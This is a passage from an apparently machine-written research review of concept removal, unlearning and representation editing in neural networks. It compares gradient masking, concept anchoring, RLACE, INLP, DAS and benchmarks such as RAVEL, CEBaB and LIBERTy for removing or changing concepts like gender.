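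Wybitul and colleagues used the same task, texts, unlearning methods and range of settings for every model, so differences in damage must come from the models, apart from random variation. The models differ because of the masking, so the experiment is good evidence that masking during training reduces the damage from later unlearning. It complements the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, who kept the classifier fixed and varied the correlation in the data.

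It is less certain that lower entanglement causes the reduction, because masking may also change other things, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. One is *localisation*, meaning where in the network the knowledge is stored. Selective gradient masking was designed to concentrate knowledge in a few parameters, and unlearning may do less harm because it can change those parameters and leave the rest alone. Wybitul and colleagues define entanglement broadly enough to include shared parameters, but their scores measure only the final layer's vectors.

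Another possible explanation is that the model processes 10% of articles without its biology part, which trains the rest of the network to manage when that part is missing. If unlearning then damages the biology part, predictions on other subjects should suffer little, no matter how close together the vectors are.

The models also started with different losses. To correct for this, the researchers measured each model's change from its own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may not represent the same amount of forgetting in a model that knew less biology to begin with. They also trained only one model at each level of masking, so the five repetitions of each unlearning run show how much unlearning varies, but not how much two models trained the same way would differ.

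*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) provides some evidence that doesn't depend on reserved parameters. They take a trained model and add a training term that pulls together its representations of different versions of each text to forget, such as a paraphrase, and pushes them away from its representations of the texts to retain. In one version of the experiment, they reshaped the representations without any term that rewarded forgetting, then applied an ordinary unlearning method. The method worked better than it did without the reshaping, so localisation in a reserved part is unlikely to explain the whole benefit, although the reshaping itself may already weaken some of the knowledge.

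### How a removed concept can come back

A model's loss on biology text can rise even if the knowledge is still in its weights, so a common check is to retrain the model on the removed subject and see how quickly it recovers. With a model trained on Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million tokens of biology text to undo selective gradient masking, but only 13 million to undo representation misdirection. Models trained on filtered data, which had seen hardly any biology, needed 85 to 92 million, so the masked model relearned the subject about as slowly as they did.

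Relearning is still indirect evidence, because nobody can read biology off the weights of a language model. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, therefore used networks small enough to inspect. These have two layers and learn logical formulas such as

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)

The network must output "yes" if all the variables in at least one bracketed group, or clause, are true. Each clause represents a concept. After training, the first layer's weights visibly encode the clauses. Some neurons detect them, and others suppress false positives.

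The researchers removed one clause with three methods. Gradient ascent trains the network to get that clause wrong. The task-vector method trains a copy to recognise the clause better and then changes the original's weights in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the original on everything else. The researchers tuned the methods so that the network no longer recognised the clause at all but still recognised the other clauses.

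All three methods passed that behavioural test. But after gradient ascent or the task-vector method, the weights encoding the clause pointed in almost the same direction as before, with a cosine distance of at most 0.017 (0 means identical and 1 means unrelated). After distillation, the distance was about 1.

Kodama and colleagues then trained the edited networks on the other clauses only, for up to 60 rounds. They counted the removed clause as recovered if the network recognised it in 80% of cases. They did this with formulas whose clauses used separate variables and with formulas whose clauses shared some, which gives two levels of entanglement:

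| Removal method | Recovered, separate variables | Recovered, shared variables |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46%, typically after 37 rounds | 83%, typically after 25 rounds |
| Task vector | 83%, typically after 14 rounds | 100%, typically after 6 rounds |
| Distillation | 0% | 6%, after 59 rounds |

The network could often recognise the clause again without seeing any examples of it. At least when the clauses had no variables in common, it can't have learned the clause from the new data, so the information must have survived the removal. Recovery was faster and more frequent when clauses shared variables. Entanglement is a plausible reason, since training on one clause would also restore parts of the clauses that share its variables. But the removal had also changed the weights slightly less in those networks, which may have made it easier to undo.

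The researchers also compared the direction the weights moved during recovery with the direction the removal had moved them. After the task-vector method, on average between 91% and 100% of the recovery movement's length lay along the line of the removal. For clauses of four to eight variables, random movement would give only about 30% to 40%. This is strong evidence that recovery reverses the removal rather than happening by random drift. After gradient ascent, the pattern was similar but less consistent.

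### Giving a concept a place in advance

If concepts are easier to remove when they stand apart, researchers can try to arrange this during training. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, describe how they did so in the colour-reconstruction network from the previous section. They scaled each colour's internal vector, here of four numbers, to length 1 and tied red to the direction v = (1, 0, 0, 0). For samples labelled as red, they added a penalty of

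1 − z·v

where z is the colour's vector. The penalty is zero when z points exactly in the chosen direction. A second term keeps the vectors from bunching together.

Only about 83 of the 96,064 training samples (0.09%) had a red label. The labels were deliberately unreliable, so pure red received one only 8% of the time, and an orange halfway between red and yellow about 0.8% of the time. Similar colours still ended up near red without labels of their own.

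The direction is fixed so that researchers can predict what an ablation will damage. Removing the red component changes z to z − (z·v)v. The change has length z·v, which is the cosine of the angle between the colour and red. If the network's output responds in proportion to the change, the squared error in the reconstructed colour is proportional to the square of that cosine. A colour at 60 degrees from red should have a quarter of red's error, and a colour at 90 degrees should have none.

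Fraser and Wielopolski tested this by comparing the error for each colour with the square of its similarity to red, which they calculated from hue, saturation and brightness. In their best model, R² was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. It averaged 0.95 over all 60 training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky run. They had also predicted that red would turn into medium grey, which would give an error of 0.25. The measured error for red was 0.28, while lime, cyan and purple had no error.

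The prediction depends on more than geometry, because it assumes that a colour's calculated similarity to red matches the angle between their vectors, which training encourages but doesn't guarantee. The paper's appendix also describes a slightly different edit, which affects only colours on red's side of the space and removes less from those further from red. Taken literally, this edit would make the error grow with the fourth power of the cosine. The close fit therefore shows that the side effects are orderly and fade with distance from red, but it supports the exact derivation less strongly.

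### Deleting the direction permanently

The researchers also tried to delete red by setting to zero every weight that writes to or reads from the first number. In the same model, this ruined cyan as well as red, and R² fell to 0.37. The network had placed cyan, red's opposite, at the other end of the same axis. The earlier edit didn't affect cyan because it didn't change that side of the axis.

The next models used five numbers and extra penalties that pushed all colours away from the first axis. These penalties were strong early in training and faded later, while the labelled samples pulled red into the cleared space. In the best of these models, deleting the weights raised red's error to 0.34, close to the one third expected for a random colour, and left cyan intact.

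This time the error grew roughly with the cube of the similarity (R² = 0.98). The researchers hadn't predicted this, but afterwards suggested that it happens because the network rescales each vector to length 1 after the deletion. A calculation partly supports their explanation. For a colour at 60 degrees from red, deletion and rescaling move the vector from (0.5, 0.87) to (0, 1), and the square of the distance moved is 13% of the same figure for red. A cubic curve gives 12.5%, though the two differ more for colours closer to red.

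Permanent deletion was also less dependable. R² averaged 0.86 over 60 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the researchers had chosen their best model partly for its high R². In later experiments, Fraser found that specifying which colour should replace red made the results consistent.

The method also works for a concept that needs more than one direction. In another experiment, the researchers confined vivid colours to two of the four numbers and deleted both. Results got worse for all the vivid colours they checked but didn't change for black, grey and white.

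### The follow-up in transformers

A colour network has few ways to route information around a deleted direction, but a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, has many. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* mentions that information could bypass the edit through connections that skip layers, or through attention to other words where the concept appears.

In ongoing work, *Concept control in transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring* (Fraser, 2026) tests the method in a small transformer that completes equations such as "red + blue = purple". The labels apply to whole equations, so the training procedure has to identify which word is red. By about August 2026, Fraser had used an extra penalty to tie red to a chosen direction with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the penalty, the other colours had also moved towards that direction.

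Fraser had not yet tested what happens when the direction is removed. The existing results therefore show that a concept can be given a place in a transformer, but not that deleting it there has predictable side effects. Fraser chose colours over ordinary language to make a failure easier to interpret. If the method fails on colour equations, the method is probably at fault, whereas a failure in a large language model could have many other causes.

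### Concentrating harmful concepts in language models

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, try to make harmfulness easier to separate from other concepts in full-sized language models. The paper appeared at ICML in 2026 as *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*. Their method, COCA, rewrites the training examples so that the model first names any unsafe concept in a request, then checks it, and only then answers or refuses. The aim is to concentrate information about harm in a few directions, where a linear edit can act on it.

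The researchers tested COCA with several methods that adjust a model's internal vectors. One of them, LoFiT, trains small additions to the output of attention heads. After LoFiT with ordinary training data, 44.9% of disguised harmful requests got past Llama-3.1-8B. With the rewritten data, 10.4% did, and the average score in mathematics and programming barely changed, from 43.6% to 44.3%. Harmful and harmless requests were also further apart in plots of the model's vectors.

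These results show that the model refuses more reliably, not that a concept has been removed. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so some information about harm must remain. The improvement may also come from the reasoning itself rather than the new arrangement of the vectors. When one generic phrase replaced the specific concepts in the examples, more attacks succeeded, which is compatible with both explanations.

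Yang and colleagues motivate COCA with an impossibility theorem for nonlinear removal. According to the 2025 version, if vectors contain any information about a concept, the only edit that makes them independent of it without extra distortion is to replace them all with their average, which also destroys all the other information they contain.

This claim is too strong as stated. Suppose the first entry of a vector is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on an unrelated property, with all four combinations equally common. Setting the first entry to zero makes the vectors fully independent of gender, keeps the other property and causes an average squared change of 1. Replacing every vector with the average causes an average squared change of 2. The unavoidable loss depends on how strongly the concepts are related, as in Zhao and Gordon's bound.

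## Do results from synthetic settings carry over to natural language?

Two findings from the synthetic pictures also appear in natural text. Probing a model and testing its behaviour can give different results about whether a concept is gone, and changing a concept usually works better than removing it. RLACE's advantage over INLP is less consistent. These comparisons are rough because the picture and text experiments also used different models and measures.

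### The case for clean concepts

One argument for synthetic tests is that a method that fails on independent concepts is unlikely to work on entangled ones. Failure is a good reason to distrust a method, but the method could still work on natural language, because a synthetic test can be harder in ways that don't matter for gender. For instance, INLP deleted only one direction in *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, which was probably too few for shape but could in principle be enough for a binary gender label.

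The other argument is that researchers can tell whether a failure comes from the method or from an entangled representation only when they know the correct answer. If a result differs from that answer, they can try another method on the same pictures. Trying RLACE this way provided evidence that INLP partly caused the original failure.

### The case against

Synthetic data with independent concepts lacks the entanglement that makes gender ablations hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues found that INLP did the most damage on real text when the labels were correlated, so testing only on balanced data would have missed the problem. Researchers can build correlations into synthetic data or train networks with set degrees of entanglement, but they still need to know how entangled gender is in the model they are studying.

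Gender also has no agreed ground truth on which to base a synthetic dataset. Nobody disputes which figures are ovals, but anyone who builds a synthetic version of gender has to decide whether to include the link between "nurse" and women. A perfect score would show only that a method removes gender as the designer defined it.

Finally, networks may encode shapes more simply than meanings. The project page describes its visual concepts as largely linear and warns of a "translation gap" between them and gender bias in language models. A linear method could therefore succeed on the pictures but leave much of the gender information in text, as LEACE did with the biographies. But nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of concept with the same probes, and image encoders don't represent concepts as simple sums of independent parts either.

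### Which findings recur?

| Finding | Synthetic pictures | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Probes and behaviour disagree | After one step of INLP, probes lost the concept but class predictions stayed accurate | In BERT, probe accuracy didn't indicate how much word prediction relied on a property |
| Changing a concept works better than removing it | Gradient-based edits changed the predicted class, while INLP barely affected it | AlterRep was more reliable than INLP in BERT |
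| RLACE beats INLP | Yes | Yes on the biographies, but not for verb agreement in BERT |
| RLACE is unstable | Longer training often made the results worse | In BERT, scores fluctuated when it removed many directions |

The disagreement between probes and behaviour is the most convincing of these, because it has appeared with different models, concepts and methods. It probably occurs because probes and later layers can use different directions, which can happen with either pictures or text.

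The advantage of changing a concept over removing it depends more on how researchers measure success. In the pictures, a change succeeds if the classifier predicts the new class, and a removal succeeds if the classifier does no better than chance, so the two have no common scale. Canby and colleagues used a common scale for BERT, but it may be unfair to removal.

RLACE's lead on the pictures may depend on how many directions each method can delete. There, INLP was limited to one direction while RLACE could delete up to 15. For BERT, Canby and colleagues chose the best number for each method (8 for INLP and 33 for RLACE), and INLP did slightly better. The experiments also differed in the encoder and in whether the predictions came from a newly trained classifier or from the model's own output layer. The reversal therefore can't be attributed to the difference between pictures and language.

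### The same methods on word pairs and biographies

A fairer test applies the same methods, model and measure to both kinds of data. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, come close to this for gender. Their method, SSAE, learns concepts from the differences between the vectors of paired texts. They compared it with a linear probe and several ordinary sparse autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B, using single words that differ only in gender and then the biographies. The score measures how well what a method has learned correlates with the concept labels, and 1 is perfect:

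| Method | Word pairs | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| SSAE | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GemmaScope autoencoder | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| ReLU autoencoder | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 0.82 | 0.78 |

On the biographies, the linear probe overtook SSAE, and the autoencoder that did worst on the word pairs did best of the four ordinary ones. The biography results are noisy (±0.21 for SSAE and ±0.23 for TopK), so the exact order is uncertain. Still, the word pairs would have been a poor guide to choosing a method for the biographies.

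The probe's gain may come from using profession and other correlates of gender in the biographies, rather than from finding gender more precisely. The probe was trained to predict the labels, and using these correlates can raise a score based on correlation with those labels. The experiment measured how well methods find a concept, not how well they remove it.

### RAVEL: changing one fact about Paris

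Some benchmarks fall between shapes and biographies. They use natural language but control what differs between two inputs. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, tested whether methods can change one attribute of a named thing without changing the others. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For its 3,552 cities, the attributes are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The test works by swapping parts of representations:

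1. Give the model two texts, such as "Paris is in the continent of" and "Tokyo is a large city".
2. Take the vector at the end of each city's name. Replace the part of the Paris vector that is supposed to encode the continent with the same part of the Tokyo vector.
3. Let the model continue the first text. It should now answer "Asia".
4. Make the same swap in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

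If x is the Paris vector, x′ is the Tokyo vector and the rows of W are the directions that a method has found for the continent, the edited vector is

(I − WᵀW)x + WᵀWx′

The first term is a projection like INLP's, and the second replaces the removed component with a value from a real input. The Cause score is the percentage of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the Iso score is the percentage that leave another attribute unchanged. These scores correspond to completeness and selectivity, but RAVEL measures them from the model's answers instead of with probes. The overall score is the average of Cause and Iso.

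The researchers tested Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, using facts it usually got right. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds directions by training on the swaps themselves. Multi-task DAS (MDAS) also penalises changes to the other attributes. The researchers also used RLACE to find directions, then swapped them instead of deleting them:

| Method | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
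|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLACE directions | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Leaving the model unedited would give a score of about 48, because it would preserve nearly all the attributes and change none. On average, the RLACE directions scored barely higher than that.

A linear probe could identify the continent of 96% of unseen cities, so the reason isn't that the information was hard to detect. Yet swapping the RLACE directions changed the model's answer only 21% of the time, compared with 69% for MDAS. The probe used an earlier layer than the swaps did, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the pattern from the pictures.

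### Gender in RAVEL

Two of the attributes concern gender. One is the gender of Nobel laureates, and the other is whether the model expects "he" or "she" for an occupation. The appendix gives separate results for each attribute. On new entities, they were:

| Attribute | RLACE: target changed | RLACE: others preserved | MDAS: target changed | MDAS: others preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laureate's gender | 71% | 95% | 78% | 93% |
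| Occupation's gender association | 44% | 94% | 70% | 85% |
| City's country | 56% | 38% | 66% | 83% |
| City's language | 48% | 45% | 52% | 86% |

Gender was easier to separate from other attributes than a city's country or language was. MDAS could often change the expected pronoun for an occupation without changing the model's answers about the job's duties, industry or place of work. This is encouraging for separating gender from profession, but RAVEL doesn't check whether editing an occupation's gender association also affects factual gender.

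All five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language, although their training objectives differed. Huang and colleagues suggest that changing either attribute may unavoidably change the other. The agreement between methods is evidence that the model itself links the two, but not proof, because all five edited the same single position in the text. *HyperDAS* (2025) points out that researchers often use a rule of thumb to choose which position to edit.

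It is debatable whether a perfect edit to one concept should leave related concepts unchanged. *SAEBench* (2025), which uses RAVEL to evaluate sparse autoencoders, describes the ideal as making a model believe that Paris is in Japan while it still believes that Parisians speak French. But if Paris really were in Japan, its people would probably speak Japanese. Similarly, a female nurse might have chosen another profession if she were a man, so it is unclear whether an edit to gender should leave profession unchanged. RAVEL has a definite right answer only because its designers adopted the convention that everything else should stay the same.

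Newer work has applied the benchmark to other models. *MIB* (2025) found that swapping the whole vector also fails to separate attributes in Gemma-2 2B, while DAS finds a usable signal in the middle layers. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses MDAS to isolate a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) follows *MIB*'s scoring, in which half of the questions are about the attribute that should change, so an edit that does nothing would still get about half of the answers right.

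### CEBaB: reviews edited by people

RAVEL swaps representations, whereas *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses texts edited by people. The researchers started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to change what a review said about the food, service, ambience or noise, while leaving everything else as it was. A worker might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster", or delete the mention of lobster. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then labelled each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

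The pairs show how much a concept affects a classifier. Changing a review's description of the food from negative to positive raised people's ratings by an average of 1.84 stars and a BERT classifier's predictions by 1.90. For noise, the figures were 0.72 and 0.75. A method such as INLP can estimate the same effect by editing the vector of the original review. Its error is the distance between that estimate and the classifier's actual response to the edited text.

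Deleting the lobster from a review gives a correct result to compare concept removal against. Many reviews don't mention the food, so Canby and colleagues' objection that no real sentence matches a vector without the concept doesn't apply here.

A simple baseline beat most of the explanation methods. It finds another review whose labels match those the edited text should have, and uses the classifier's output for that review. INLP was among the best at predicting the direction of an effect, but not its size. Guerner and colleagues later tested whether it helps to set a concept to a new value after removing it, by adding the matching part of other reviews' vectors. For a BERT classifier that predicts the number of stars, the errors were:

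| Method | Direction | Size | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, removal | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| INLP, new value | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| LEACE, removal | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| LEACE, new value | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Setting a concept to a new value instead of removing it reduced all the errors here, but it didn't always help elsewhere. In GPT-2, the direction estimated by either approach was almost unrelated to the real one. Part of the advantage of setting a new value comes from extra information. About 39% of the pairs in the dataset change an aspect between positive and negative, but removal can only predict what happens when an aspect becomes unknown.

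Human edits aren't perfectly controlled either. In one pair, workers were supposed to make the ambience negative or unknown. They wrote "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", and the ratings differ by four stars. According to the labels, only the ambience changed, but the reviewer's overall opinion changed too.

### What swapping "he" for "she" can fix

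The equivalent for gender is a *minimal pair*, two texts that differ only in words such as "he" and "she". Such pairs can solve one of the problems that LEACE had with the 1,000 nurses and surgeons. There, a female nurse at (1, 0.5) and a male nurse at (−1, 2) differ by (2, −1.5), and so do a female surgeon at (1, −2) and a male surgeon at (−1, −0.5). The pairs therefore give the direction that LEACE missed, whose deletion removes gender and leaves profession intact.

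Pairs also provide a target for edits that change gender. Researchers can encode the "he" version of a biography and compare its vector with the edited vector of the "she" version. For edits that remove gender, the target could be a version with "they", although a model may read "they" as several people or someone non-binary. After a successful ablation, a classifier should predict the same profession for the "he" and "she" versions, which is easy to check on real biographies.

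### What it cannot fix

Names are harder to swap than pronouns. "Nancy" has no single male counterpart, and a replacement may also suggest a different age or ethnicity. Even with pronouns, changing "her husband" to "his husband" also changes the person's sexual orientation, while changing it to "his wife" also changes the gender of a second person.

Biographies are harder still, because swapping the gender changes only names, pronouns and titles and leaves every other clue in place. A woman's biography rewritten to be about a man may still have a career and wording more typical of women in the data. An ablation can remove the difference between the two versions and still leave enough information to guess the original gender.

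Pairs don't cover stereotypes either, because "nurse" has no male form to swap in, and replacing it with "surgeon" would change the profession. An edit learned from "he" and "she" may weaken the association between nurses and women if the network uses the same signal for the pronouns and the association, but the pairs don't specify how much weaker the association should be.

### Letting the change spread

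Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, call human-written edits an "imperfect proxy" and instead have a language model write the texts from an explicit causal graph, which specifies which concepts influence which others and by how much. When the researchers change one concept, the concepts it influences change too, and the language model then writes the new text. Random influences, such as the writer's persona, stay the same. The three datasets are about diagnosing diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence.

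Suppose that in the graph, gender affects a candidate's years of experience. Changing the gender could then change the experience too, and the new CV would reflect both. The graph therefore determines what someone's CV would have looked like if they had been a man, which no one can determine for a real person. But the answer holds only in the world the graph describes, and the researchers call their counterfactuals "silver" for a similar reason.

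A minimal pair measures the effect of gender with everything else held fixed, while *LIBERTy* also includes the effects that gender has through other concepts. An ablation that removes gender but leaves experience alone should match the minimal-pair effect, but it can miss much of the effect that *LIBERTy* measures. Researchers therefore have to decide which effect they want before using either as a test. Toker and colleagues evaluated linear erasure and other explanation methods on five models, and the best results came from finding similar existing texts, much like the simple baseline in CEBaB. They also found that the outputs of some models, such as GPT-4o, changed very little in response to demographic concepts, possibly because of safety training. For such a model, an ablation that fails to remove the concept and changes nothing could still give nearly the right answer.
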